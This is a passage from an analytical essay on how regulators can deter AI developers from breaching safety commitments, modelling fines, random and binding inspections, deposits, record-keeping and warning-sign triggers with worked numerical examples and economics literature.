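Wrongful findings complicate the calculation further. Let inspections find every real breach but also wrongly accuse 2% of the honest developers they check. Since honesty now carries a risk as well, what deters lying is the difference between the two error-prone outcomes:

p = G / ((d − 0.02) × F)

The minimum rises from 20% to 20.4%, and an honest developer faces an expected fine of about $4.1 million per report. Stigler argues more generally that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the advantage of staying innocent.

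Making the fine ten times larger and inspecting a tenth as often leaves this $4.1 million average unchanged, but makes wrongful fines rarer and larger. About one honest report in 245 leads to a wrongful fine of $1 billion under the original policy, while about one in 2,450 leads to a wrongful fine of $10 billion under the harsher one.

If deterrence works perfectly, nobody lies, and every breach that inspectors report is a false alarm. A court that understands this may well hesitate to impose a $10 billion fine. The natural remedy is to require a second, independent test before any fine, which would cut the error rate from 2% to 0.04% and the expected wrongful fine to about $80,000. The second test helps only if it does not share a flaw with the first, and it would not resolve disputes about wording, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

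Inaccurate inspections do much more damage than large fines. If inspections find 60% of breaches and wrongly accuse 20% of honest developers, the minimum inspection probability is 50%, and an honest developer's expected fine is $100 million, half the cost of the full safeguards that its model does not need.

#### How developers respond to risk

A developer that dislikes risk is easier to deter with a rare, ruinous penalty. For example, a developer might have $10 billion in assets and value money by its square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk. A $10 billion penalty then deters it at a probability of about 1.1%, instead of the 2% needed for a risk-neutral developer. However, honest developers also dislike risk, and wrongful fines expose them to it. This objection grows with the error rate of inspections and disappears if they never err.

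A large but unlikely penalty may deter less than its expected value suggests. Becker reports a common belief among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment. If executives think this way, a 2% chance of losing $10 billion will deter them less than a 20% chance of losing $1 billion, although the expected loss is $200 million in both cases. A company that already expects to fail may respond similarly, since the owners of a bankrupt company are no worse off if more of a fine goes unpaid.

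#### Small breaches, large breaches and cover-ups

Applying the maximum penalty to every breach removes what Stigler calls "marginal deterrence", the incentive to stop at a small breach. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Suppose an AI developer gains $20 million by running a shortened version of a safeguard and $200 million by leaving it out. If both breaches carry a $1 billion penalty, a developer that has already decided on the shortened version can gain another $180 million without risking a larger penalty.

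Graded penalties solve this. With p at 20%, a fine of $100 million for the small breach and $1 billion for the large one adds $180 million to the expected penalty, which matches the extra gain. The inspector can also look harder for larger breaches. Stigler expects the state to pursue serious offenders more tenaciously, so that both the punishment and the chance of detection rise with the offense. Repeated breaches raise a similar problem. If each report has a 20% chance of inspection, a developer that files five false reports has a 67% chance of at least one inspection, but if the law imposes a single fine however many breaches inspectors find, the later ones carry too little extra penalty.

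Large penalties may also encourage developers to spend money on concealment. Ahmadzadeh cites a 2022 model by Palonen and Pekkarinen in which a regulated firm can pay to make verification less likely. How much a larger fine adds to this incentive depends on when the developer acts. Before the rule-setter picks which reports to inspect, halving the detection rate from 1 to 0.5 is worth p × 0.5 × F to a dishonest developer. This is $100 million under both the $1 billion and the $10 billion policy, because p falls in proportion as F rises. Once the developer knows that an inspector is coming, the same concealment is worth 0.5 × F, which is $500 million under the first policy and $5 billion under the second. The rule-setter can respond by penalizing obstruction separately and by securing the relevant records before it announces its picks.

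Punishment can also harm the punisher. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organization that decides both what to audit and how severely to punish, and harsher punishment harms the organization whether or not anyone breaks the rules. In the paper's example of a hospital that audits access to patient records, heavy fines create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. Similarly, an AI company threatened with a ruinous fine might discourage its staff from writing down doubts about a test, which would leave less evidence in the records for an inspector to find.

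### Harm that the developer could never repay

Making a developer pay damages after an accident may not deter it from breaking a safety commitment if the accident would cost far more than the developer could pay. If each breach in the running example has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, its expected harm is $1 billion, five times the developer's $200 million gain. But a developer that owns $10 billion can lose only that much, so its expected damages are 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. This is less than its gain, so it breaks the commitment.

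A penalty for the breach itself avoids the problem because it does not depend on an accident. With a 20% chance of inspection, a $1 billion fine is enough, and the developer can afford it. The prospect of that fine gives the developer a reason to comply even when a disaster would be so large that nobody could collect damages afterward.

A penalty of this kind also requires less information. Friedman's *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (1981) compares two rules, one that sets an offender's expected punishment equal to the damage done and one that sets punishment high enough to deter, and shows that both are special cases of a more general rule. Basing the fine on damage would require estimating how likely and how severe a disaster is, and experts may disagree enormously about both. To deter the breach, the rule-setter has to know what the developer gains from it and be confident that the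 harm exceeds that gain.

The drawback is that the rule-setter has to define the breach precisely and pay to look for it, and will punish some breaches that would never have hurt anyone. Damages after an accident avoid these problems, and the two approaches work well together. If a developer already expects to pay $100 million in damages, inspections only have to provide the other $100 million of deterrence. With a $1 billion fine, that requires about a 10% chance that a breach is fined.

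Harm on this scale also weakens the case for random inspection. In the running example, inspecting 20% of the "below threshold" reports instead of all of them saves $1.44 million per model. If this policy fails to deter, the 10% of models above the threshold run without safeguards, with an expected harm of 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million per model. The saving is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 1.4%. Nobody could know a developer's hidden gain and attitude to risk well enough to be that confident, so with inspections this cheap, the rule-setter should check every request for lighter safeguards. If an inspection costs $50 million because of delays and exposed secrets, random inspection saves $36 million, and the break-even chance rises to 36%. Random inspection makes most sense where each inspection is very costly or a breach does limited harm.

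### Delays, certificates and deposits

A rule-setter can also punish a developer by delaying its next release, which is useful when the rule-setter does not know G. Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a developer release its model ten weeks earlier, and that a detected breach delays the next release by fifty weeks. If every week is worth about the same to the developer, the penalty is five times the gain whatever a week is worth, and an inspection probability of 20% is enough when d = 1. A fine in dollars would be too small for a developer with more at stake than the rule-setter assumed.

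Delay also works against a company with little cash, and it keeps a doubtful model off the market in the meantime. But nobody receives the money the developer loses, and customers have to go without the model, so a delay lacks the low social cost that Becker's argument attributes to fines. A court also cannot undo a wrongful delay by refunding it like a fine, and losing a year matters in a fast-moving market. A delayed release may also matter little to a developer that gets most of its advantage from using the model internally.

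A developer whose certificate is withdrawn loses the business that depends on it. Das and colleagues mention a comparable penalty for benefit fraud, losing eligibility for future government services. In the running example, the certificate would have to be worth at least $1 billion to the developer at an inspection probability of 20%. It could be worth that much if governments or large customers buy only from certified developers, but close to nothing if they ignore certification. A company that expects to leave the market soon has little future business to lose, so withdrawal would be a weak deterrent, like a fine on a poor company. Permanent withdrawal is also too severe for small breaches, for which a short suspension would preserve marginal deterrence.

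A deposit is money that the developer hands over in advance and forfeits if an inspector finds a breach, so the rule-setter does not have to pursue a company that has spent its cash or moved its assets abroad. But honest developers also have to tie up the money. If this costs them 4% of the deposit per model, a $1 billion deposit costs $40 million, far more than the $1.8 million it would take to inspect every "below threshold" report.

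Deposits look better when inspections are expensive. Suppose an inspection costs $50 million, never misses a breach and takes place before release, so a caught developer also loses its gain. Inspecting every request for lighter safeguards then costs $45 million per model on average. Under the second formula for the minimum probability, a deposit of about $275 million lets the rule-setter inspect only 42% of requests. The inspections then cost about $19 million per model and the deposit about $11 million, for a total of $30 million, the lowest that any deposit can achieve with these figures. A $1 billion deposit would reduce the inspection probability to 16.7% but raise the total to $47.5 million, more than the cost of inspecting every request with no deposit.

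## Inspectors who cannot bind themselves to inspect

These calculations assume that the inspector carries out the inspections it has announced. In the running example, announcing a 25% chance of inspection should keep every developer honest. But an inspector that believes every developer is honest expects to find nothing, and it can save $2 million for each inspection it skips. Developers that foresee this will ignore the announcement and start to cheat, which makes inspections worthwhile again.

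A binding inspection rule takes this choice away from the inspector. Without one, the two sides are in an inspection game.

### Solving the inspection game

Suppose the developer decides whether to run a safeguard, and the inspector decides whether to check. The solution needs one new quantity, B, the inspector's benefit from catching a breach. B could include harm the inspector stops, a share of the fine, or credit for the agency's staff. The table gives each side's expected payoff, leaving out any harm that happens whether or not the inspector checks, because that harm cannot affect the decision to check.

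| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, inspector −k | Developer 0, inspector 0 |
| Developer breaches | Developer G − d × F, inspector d × B − k | Developer G, inspector 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the developer complies. But if the developer always complies, the inspector stops checking, the developer starts breaching its commitments, and the inspector has a reason to check again. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, both must be unpredictable.

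Let q be the probability that the developer breaches. A check brings the inspector q × d × B on average and costs k. If the benefit were larger than the cost, the inspector would always check, and if it were smaller, the inspector never would. It is willing to check only some of the time when the two are equal, which gives

q = k / (d × B)

The developer is willing to breach only some of the time when its expected penalty equals its gain. This gives the familiar formula

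p = G / (d × F)

With B = $100 million and d = 1, the developer breaches 2% of the time and the inspector checks 20% of the time. If F doubles to $2 billion, inspections fall from 20% to 10%, but breaches stay at 2% because F does not appear in the formula for q. Each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs. With F at its original $1 billion, lowering the detection rate d to 0.5 doubles breaches to 4% and inspections to 40%.

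This equilibrium exists only if G is positive but less than d × F, and k is positive but less than d × B. If G exceeds d × F, the developer breaches even when it is sure of an inspection. If k exceeds d × B, the inspector would not check even a certain breach, so the developer always breaches. Even below that limit, the developer breaches half the time if the inspector counts the full cost of delays and exposed secrets, which makes k $50 million.

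An inspector checking "below threshold" reports is looking for a few false claims among many true ones, because 90 of 100 models are below the threshold. The inspector is again indifferent when 2% of the reports it receives are false, which happens when about 18% of the ten developers with dangerous models lie. Even if all ten lied, only 10% of the reports would be false, so an inspector with B below $20 million would never check, and all ten would lie.

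### Whether larger penalties deter

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this game to attack the economic theory of deterrence, including the work of Becker and Stigler. His example is a driver who is tempted to speed. Police have less reason to patrol when drivers obey the law, but he argues that economists treat the chance of meeting the police like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on what people do. He calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island.

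Tsebelis accepts that a higher fine may reduce speeding for a while, but argues that the police then notice and patrol less, so speeding returns to its old level. He finds that paying people to obey the law likewise reduces patrols but not violations. If he is right, the refunds in Border and Sobel's scheme would let an unbound inspector inspect less without making developers more honest. Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries and concludes that anyone who wants fewer violations must change the monitoring agency's payoffs. In the running example, that means lowering k or raising B.

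Tsebelis offers weak empirical support. He cites a 1978 review by Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. But Tsebelis also suggests that governments may toughen penalties when crime rises, which would hide a deterrent effect in the data. He repeated his claim in the title of his next article on the subject, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990).

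Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that his result holds only for discrete choices and sufficiently small changes in payoffs. The running example illustrates the second limit. A fine of $150 million is less than the $200 million gain, so every developer breaches. Raising the fine to $1 billion cuts breaches from 100% to 2%, but further increases have no effect. Fines under SB 53 could be in the millions, so AI developers may well be in the range where larger penalties reduce breaches.

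Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that penalties affect behavior when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had considered police who choose their patrol rate before drivers decide whether to speed. He argued that a rate above equilibrium cannot last, because drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to cut back. This is correct if the police remain free to cut back, but a binding inspection rule would hold them to the higher rate, which would deter speeding. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis replied to alternative models with two of his own. One makes each side unsure of the other's payoffs, the other gives both sides more options, and both lead to his original conclusion.

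Penalties can also deter breaches if the inspector benefits from them. Suppose the inspector keeps 10% of each fine and gains nothing else from catching a breach. B is then $100 million when the fine is $1 billion, and $200 million when it is $2 billion. Doubling the fine halves breaches from 2% to 1%, because it gives the inspector a stronger reason to inspect.

It is also doubtful that real players settle into the equilibrium. Tsebelis argues that people who switch to whatever has been working better will end up there. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* solves essentially the same game, played by an AI solver and an auditor, and finds that learning does not generally lead them to the equilibrium. Breaches might instead rise and fall as each side reacts to the other. Inspectors may also be slow to cut back on inspections when penalties rise, as Rauhut and Junker (2009) argue from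 laboratory experiments in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. An agency that sets its inspection plan once a year would be slow to adjust, so a larger fine could deter developers at least until the next plan.

### What a binding rule is worth

The next table compares inspectors with and without a binding rule. It uses the earlier figure of $1 billion for the expected harm from a breach and covers the case where inspections come too late to prevent that harm.

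| Inspector | Penalty | Inspection probability | Breaches | Inspection cost per model | Expected harm per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not bound | $1 billion | 20% | 2% | $0.40 million | $20 million |
| Not bound | $2 billion | 10% | 2% | $0.20 million | $20 million |
| Bound | $1 billion | 21% | none | $0.42 million | none |
| Bound | $2 billion | 10.5% | none | $0.21 million | none |

At a penalty of $1 billion, an inspector who is bound to inspect spends only $20,000 more per model than one who is not, and avoids $20 million of expected harm. The bound inspector needs to inspect only slightly more often, but must continue after developers have begun to keep their commitments.

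The auditor has the same advantage in the hospital audits that Blocki and colleagues model. It commits to its audit probabilities and penalty, and the employee then chooses the most profitable violation. The auditor does better this way than in any equilibrium where the two choose simultaneously. Blocki and colleagues also count it as a merit that the scheme works even when employees know how it operates, much as a good encryption method stays secure after publication. However, they assume that the auditor will keep its commitment. An inspector of AI developers that publishes its inspection probabilities still has to convince developers that it will follow them.

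A binding rule can also make things worse. If a law fixes the inspection rate at exactly 10% and the penalty is $1 billion, the expected penalty is only $100 million and every developer breaches. The inspector can see this happening but is not allowed to inspect more often. The law should therefore set a minimum rate. With a minimum of 10%, the inspector can still raise its rate to 20%, as it would without any rule, and breaches stay at 2%. A minimum just above 20% eliminates breaches.

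### Inspectors that meet the same developer again

An inspector that deals with a developer for years has a reason to keep its word even if nobody can force it to. In *Relational Enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) model an overseer that cannot bind itself and a firm that reports its own breaches. The firm's effort only partly controls whether it complies, and breaches tend to persist. In the equilibria that are best for the overseer, it achieves the maximum possible compliance by inspecting at regular, predictable intervals. When the firm reports a breach, the overseer stops inspecting and the firm pays fines until it complies again.

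One likely reason for the regular intervals is that a firm can see when the overseer misses a scheduled inspection. If inspections are random, the firm cannot tell whether the overseer failed to inspect as promised or the firm was not selected. Achim and Knoepfle find that the overseer would still do better if it could commit to random inspections.

The running example shows why an inspector might keep to a schedule. Suppose it inspects every model, at $2 million each, and developers will stop trusting the schedule if it ever skips one. After a skip, both sides return to the single-encounter equilibrium, where the expected harm is $20 million per model. Skipping an inspection saves $2 million once and costs $18 million on every later model. An inspector that cares about the harm would have to be extremely impatient to skip, but officials who expect to change jobs, or a government near the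 end of its term, may give later models very little weight.

### Giving the inspector a reason to inspect

Ahmadzadeh asks what happens when a regulator can bind itself to standards but not to inspections. His example is the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its emission standards are written into federal law, but Congress decides its enforcement budget each year, so the agency cannot credibly promise to audit a fixed percentage of firms.

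In Ahmadzadeh's model, a firm that cannot meet the common standard sends a message that in effect requests an inspection. The regulator has bound itself to impose an impossibly strict standard on that firm if it does not inspect. The firm would refuse this standard, and both sides would get nothing. If the regulator inspects, it can impose the strictest standard the firm will accept, which is worth at least as much to the regulator as the inspection costs. The regulator therefore inspects every time, even though it never promised to. Ahmadzadeh calls this "strategic self-punishment".

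Random inspection cannot improve on this outcome. A regulator that is free to choose whether to inspect will do so at random only if inspecting and not inspecting are worth the same to it, so it loses nothing by inspecting every time. Doing so also removes any gain from a false request, which lets the regulator tighten the common standard.

A regulator that can bind itself only to inspections does no better, and often does worse. Once an inspection has revealed what a firm can bear, the regulator imposes exactly that, so it cannot deliver the generous standard that rewarded honest firms under full commitment and made random inspections worthwhile. It may also have to inspect some dirty firms that it would prefer to exclude, because leaving too many of them uninspected would tempt it to relax the common standard to keep them operating. Ahmadzadeh's example is the first phase of the European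 Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007. Accredited auditors verified emissions strictly, but governments gave in to industry pressure and handed out far too many free allowances.

A much smaller promise, to inspect any firm that requests it, can be enough to match the best policy that does not use random inspections. The best equilibrium achieves this if even the dirtiest firm is worth more to the regulator than an inspection costs. Firms that cannot operate under the common standard request an inspection. Clean firms do not, because an inspection would bring them a stricter standard, and the regulator has no reason to inspect firms that do not ask. The promise does not recover the extra savings that random inspections and rewards make possible under full commitment.

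These results differ from those of the inspection game, where both sides have to be unpredictable, because the timing is different. In Ahmadzadeh's model, the firm has only made a request when the regulator sets the standard. In the inspection game, the developer may already have skipped the safeguard when the inspector decides whether to look. Ahmadzadeh draws a similar contrast with a 1997 model by Khalil, in which the firm acts before the audit decision and the overseer has to audit at random.

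For AI, a rule of "full safeguards unless inspected" can provide the strict fallback that Ahmadzadeh's regulator needs. If the inspector does not examine a request for lighter safeguards, the developer has to keep the full ones. An inspector that cares about wasting safeguards on harmless models therefore has a good reason to pay for an inspection, even if it expects no developer to lie. The developer would also gladly pay for the inspection.

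This arrangement works only if the inspector cannot grant lighter safeguards without inspecting. Otherwise, an inspector that trusts developers could approve their requests to save the $2 million, and developers would soon notice that it was not checking. For the same reason, the law should not treat a missed deadline as approval. An inspector that does not care about the developer's costs might leave requests unanswered, so developers also need a right to an inspection within a fixed time.

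Inspections at a developer's request cannot verify that it is running the safeguards it claims to run, because a developer that has switched one off will not ask for a check. The inspector still needs a binding rule for these hidden actions.

### Making the rule binding

The most direct method is to write a minimum number of inspections into law, because a number is easier to enforce than a probability. If the law requires a 20% chance of inspection for each of ten reports, there is an 11% chance that an honest inspector will check none of them, so an inspector who neglected the job could claim the same result was chance. Courts can easily verify whether a regulator inspected three reports out of ten, but Ahmadzadeh notes that they find it hard to verify whether it kept a promise to inspect at random. The inspector should choose the three after receiving all ten, because developers that report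 after the third inspection would otherwise know that they won't be inspected.

Requiring a fixed number of inspections works only if somebody, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, acts when the agency falls short, and if the legislature does not quietly lower the requirement. It also does not ensure that inspections are thorough. An agency that sees no point in inspecting could send a junior team for an afternoon. If this cuts the detection rate from 1 to 0.5, even a three-in-ten chance of inspection gives an expected penalty of only $150 million, which is less than the developer's gain.

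A ring-fenced budget, which the agency may spend only on inspections, reduces the temptation to skip them. In the inspection game, k is what the inspector gives up by inspecting. If the agency can spend the $2 million on other work, it gives up all of it. If the money is ring-fenced, the agency may give up only some staff effort, worth perhaps $100,000. Breaches then fall from 2% to 0.1%. This assumes that the legislature cannot take money from the fund and that money is what the agency lacks. Few people can inspect frontier AI developers, so the agency may value their time far more than the money, and ring-fencing the money would not free them from other duties.

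A public lottery makes random selection easier to check. The agency publishes the list of reports, and a draw that it does not control picks which ones to inspect. Anyone can then see which inspections should take place and ask whether they did. The agency can no longer blame chance for a lack of inspections, but it still needs a duty to follow the draw. The method also assumes that nobody can predict or rig the result and that the list is complete, because the draw cannot pick a model that its developer has concealed.

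In the simultaneous game, rewarding the inspector for each breach caught raises B and therefore reduces breaches. The effect can reverse when the inspector announces its policy first. Andreozzi (2004) studies such a game in *Rewarding policemen increases crime* and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations.

In the running example, this can happen if the inspector values each catch at $100 million and does not care about the harm from breaches. If it announces a 21% inspection probability, developers comply, and it spends $0.42 million per model without catching anyone. If it announces 19%, every developer breaches, and it gains about $18.6 million per model, so it would choose 19%. An inspector that also cared about $1 billion of expected harm would choose 21%, but a large enough bonus for each catch could lead it to choose 19% instead.

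Paying the inspector for each inspection, whatever it finds, avoids this conflict. A payment of $1.9 million would leave the inspector with a cost of $100,000 per inspection and reduce breaches to 0.1% in the simultaneous game. A payment slightly above $2 million would make it want to inspect every time. However, the payer must be able to tell a real inspection from a token one, because an inspector paid per inspection has a reason to keep each one short. A second team could repeat a sample of the inspections to check their quality. If the developer pays the inspector, as it often does with private auditors, the inspector may also have a reason to find nothing.

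## Fixed dates, surprise visits and warning signs

An inspector that reliably carries out its inspections still has to choose when to arrive. It can announce a date, come without warning, or wait for a sign of trouble. Timing matters much more for a safeguard that has to run every day than for a capability test, which the inspector can rerun later. An inspector that arrives in June may find no evidence that the safeguard was off in February.

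### When surprise is worth having

An announced inspection date encourages a company to make an effort just before the visit and relax afterward. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) work out when this problem is serious enough to justify surprise inspections. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random moments, and effort makes high quality more likely. Customers cannot see quality, so they pay according to the firm's reputation. Each inspection makes the true quality public. The regulator imposes no fines, commits to an inspection policy in advance, and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

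Effort pays off at the next inspection. The longer the firm has to wait, the less the effort is worth, because the firm prefers early income and because quality may change again before the inspector comes. Let s be the combined yearly rate at which the value of effort shrinks for these two reasons. Let v be the cost of effort as a share of the benefit it would bring if the inspector came at once. With fixed dates, the longest interval that keeps the firm working is

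ln(1/v) / s years

With random inspections that are equally likely at every moment, the average number needed per year is

s × v / (1 − v)

If s = 1 and v = 0.5, fixed dates require an inspection every 8.3 months, or 1.44 a year, while random timing requires only one a year on average. Under fixed dates, the firm's motivation is weakest just after an inspection and then rises above what is needed as the next one approaches. Random timing keeps it at the required level throughout, so the regulator needs fewer inspections.

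Fixed dates work better when the regulator mainly wants information, because random timing will sometimes send an inspector back within a week, when the regulator already knows the firm's quality. When both purposes matter, the best policy may combine fixed and random inspections. The regulator leaves a firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection, inspects a share of firms when that period ends, and inspects the rest at random at a constant rate. Varas and colleagues point out that a regulator with many firms can do this by keeping two lists, one of recently inspected firms and one of all the others.

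An AI regulator needs current information about how a developer makes safety decisions, which favors fixed dates, but it also has to deter developers from switching off expensive safeguards, which favors surprise visits. The exact formulas apply less well here because they assume that customers see each result and pay accordingly. Customers may care little about a developer's internal security, and fines may matter more. Varas and colleagues expect limited fines to shift the best policy toward fixed dates, because fines provide some of the incentive that would otherwise have to come from surprise. An inspector without a binding rule also has a reason to prefer fixed dates, since developers can see when it misses one, as in Achim and Knoepfle's model.

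### When there are too few inspectors to go around

Predictability can also help an inspector with a very small budget. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares school tests to the policing of speeding drivers. He concludes that a school should announce exactly what a test will cover when its students find learning hard, because incentives then have to be concentrated on the announced material. As Varas and colleagues summarize his result, monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise.

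In the running example, developers would gain $200 million by breaking each of 100 safety commitments, the penalty is $1 billion, and the inspector has enough money for ten inspections. If the inspector spreads these over all 100 commitments, each has a 10% chance of inspection. The expected penalty is then $100 million, so developers break all of them. If the inspector instead announces that it will inspect only the 45 commitments on biological weapons and cyberattacks, the chance rises to 22% and the expected penalty to about $222 million, so developers keep those 45. They break the other 55, as they would have anyway. The inspector keeps secret which of the 45 it will inspect and when.

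With enough money for 25 inspections, the inspector could deter breaches of all 100 commitments, and announcing a narrower focus would only do harm.

The inspector could also rotate its focus among subjects. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random crackdowns, or occasional periods of unusually intense policing, can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimize crime. For AI, though, rotation would leave the commitments that are most dangerous to break uninspected for part of the year. A permanent focus on those commitments seems better until the budget grows.

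### What records are worth

How much an inspector needs surprise depends largely on how long a breach leaves traces. Suppose that visits come at random, λ times a year on average, that a brief breach leaves evidence for τ years, and that any visit in that time finds it. The chance of catching the breach is

1 − e^(−λτ)

This reaches 20%, the minimum in the running example, when λτ is about 0.223. The table shows how many visits that takes for each developer and what they cost.

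| Traces last | Visits needed per year | Yearly cost at $2 million per visit | Yearly cost at $50 million per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 11.6 | $23 million | $580 million |
| 1 month | 2.7 | $5.4 million | $134 million |
| 6 months | 0.45 | $0.9 million | $22 million |
| 1 year | 0.22 | $0.45 million | $11 million |
| 3 years | 0.07 | $0.15 million | $3.7 million |

Requiring developers to keep records for a year instead of a month therefore saves about $4.9 million per developer per year in inspections. If delays and exposed secrets raise the cost of a visit to $50 million, it saves about $123 million. These savings alone justify the requirement if they exceed the cost of keeping the records. Extending it from one year to three saves only another $0.3 million at the lower cost per visit.

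Without such a duty, the rule-setter could keep inspections at 0.22 a year and raise the penalty instead. If a breach left traces for one month, the chance of catching it would be only 1.8%, and the penalty would have to be about $10.9 billion.

A long breach is easier to catch than a short one because a visit has more time to find it. If a developer leaves a safeguard off for six months and the traces last another month, 0.38 visits a year are enough. Records are most useful against brief breaches, such as switching off a monitoring system for a few days to finish an important training run.

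Developers write most of these records themselves and may falsify them. If inspectors detect the falsification only half the time, the number of visits required with year-long records rises from 0.22 to 0.51 a year, which is still about a fifth of the 2.7 needed with one-month traces. Year-long records lose their advantage only if inspectors miss almost four in five of the breaches those records cover. A rule-setter can make falsification harder by requiring developers to send a sealed copy of their logs to a third party every day, and by treating missing logs as a breach. Keeping the logs has drawbacks besides the cost of storage, because they would be valuable to thieves and a developer might fear that they could be used against it in a lawsuit.

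Good records also make announced inspections safer. If traces last a month and the inspector always comes in December, a developer can breach from January to October without risk. If records last a year, the December visit covers everything since the previous December. The inspector could then visit a randomly chosen fifth of developers every December. This requires 0.2 visits per developer per year, slightly fewer than inspecting at random times would, because random visits sometimes reach the same developer twice in a year. Developers would also know when to keep their staff available.

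### How much a warning sign reveals

An inspector that has some idea where to look can do better than a lottery. Suppose 2% of developers are in breach, the same rate as in the inspection game. Some warning sign, such as an odd pattern in a model's published test scores, appears in 50% of breaches and in 5% of compliant cases. Of 1,000 cases, the numbers on average are:

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
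|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Compliance | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance of a breach when the sign appears:

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

The inspector would find ten breaches by visiting the 59 cases with the sign, and about one by visiting 59 at random. But five in six developers that show the sign have done nothing wrong, so the sign justifies a visit but is far too weak on its own to justify a penalty.

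The effect on deterrence is even larger. If the inspector visits whenever the sign appears, a developer that breaches has a 50% chance of a visit and an expected penalty of $500 million. As long as every developer complies, the inspector visits only 5% of cases, at an average cost of $100,000 per case, compared with $400,000 for random visits to 20% of cases. Visiting 40% of the cases with the sign would be just enough to deter breaches and would cut the average cost to $40,000.

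A warning sign also helps an inspector who isn't bound by a rule. In the inspection game, the inspector is willing to visit only if at least 2% of the cases it might visit are breaches. The sign is ten times as likely in a breach as in a compliant case, so breaches make up 2% of the cases with the sign when they make up only 0.2% of all cases. The equilibrium breach rate therefore falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

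### Triggers that developers can see and avoid

All this assumes that breaches keep producing the warning sign, but a developer that knows what triggers a visit will try to avoid the trigger. If the inspector visits whenever a test score falls just below the capability threshold, a dishonest developer will aim for a lower score. If serious incidents trigger visits, it will describe its incidents as minor. A legal duty to report serious incidents will not stop this unless somebody else can check the description.

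If developers avoid showing the warning sign, so that it appears in only 5% of breaches instead of 50%, it is equally common among honest and dishonest developers and can't be used to tell them apart. The expected penalty for a breach is then only $50 million, so developers will breach if they don't fear other visits.

The inspector can prevent this by also visiting some developers that show no sign. Let a be the chance that the sign appears in a breach even after the developer has tried to avoid it, and let r be the chance of a random visit when there is no sign. Deterrence requires

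a + (1 − a) × r ≥ 20%

If a developer can always hide the sign, random visits have to provide the full 20%, but a random rate of about 11% is enough if the sign still appears in 10% of breaches. Hiding the sign may also be expensive. A developer that has to spend $100 million on it gains only $100 million from the breach, so a 10% random rate will deter it even if the sign never appears. A good trigger is therefore one that a dishonest developer cannot cheaply remove. Electricity use and chip purchases are fairly good triggers for large training runs, but a severity label that the developer assigns to its own incidents is a poor one.

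Keeping some triggers secret makes them harder for developers to avoid, but it also makes it harder to hold the inspector to its policy. The inspector could deposit a sealed list of triggers with a court or oversight committee, which can later check whether the inspector followed it.

Random visits are also the only way to learn what share of breaches show the warning sign. An inspector that visits only when the sign appears will never discover the ten breaches without it, so it cannot know whether the sign appears in 50% of breaches or 5%.

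### Inspecting past offenders more often

A developer's record is a warning sign that the developer cannot erase. The best-known model of targeting by past record comes from Harrington's 1988 article on enforcement when penalties are restricted. *Regulatory dealing* summarizes the puzzle that the model addresses: firms complied much of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it found and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance.

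*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes Harrington's model, in which firms move between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines. A firm's group depends on whether inspectors have found it in compliance. This can make small fines more effective, as an invented example with the same fine in both groups shows.

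Suppose the law caps the fine at $150 million, while a developer gains $200 million from each breach and keeps that gain when caught. If the inspector treats every report alike, no inspection rate can deter a breach. Suppose the inspector instead creates a light group, in which it inspects 10% of models, and a strict group, in which it inspects all of them. A developer in the light group moves to the strict group when the inspector finds a breach. Each clean inspection in the strict group gives the developer a 20% chance of returning to the light group. The developer values a gain in the next period at 90% of the same gain in the current one.

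In the strict group, a breach earns the developer $50 million after the fine but prevents it from returning to the light group that period. Counting future periods, breaching once is worth $860 million and complying is worth $900 million, so the developer complies. In the light group, breaching is worth $1.4 billion and complying once is worth only $1.26 billion, so it breaches. On average it spends a third of its time in the strict group, so it complies a third of the time, whereas the same fine produced no compliance before.

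That would be a poor result for dangerous AI models, which would run without safeguards two-thirds of the time. It is also hard to improve within this scheme, because the strict group is a punishment only if developers can get away with breaches in the light group. A developer that always complied would lose nothing by moving to the strict group, unless the extra inspections were themselves a burden. They may well be a burden for an AI developer if each one delays a release. Varas and colleagues note that a regulator can reward good performance with fewer inspections when inspections burden firms.

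Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and their compliance costs are known. Neither is true of AI developers. Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* explains the agency's leniency differently, arguing that the agency tolerates some violations in return for more compliance elsewhere.

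A safer way to use a developer's record is to keep the inspection rate in the light group high enough to deter breaches, and to inspect developers with a bad record even more often. A past breach may indicate that a developer has more to gain than the inspector assumed, or takes the penalty less seriously. Either is a good reason to inspect that developer more often, and doing so doesn't require the inspector to tolerate breaches by anyone else.

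### Lower penalties for developers that confess

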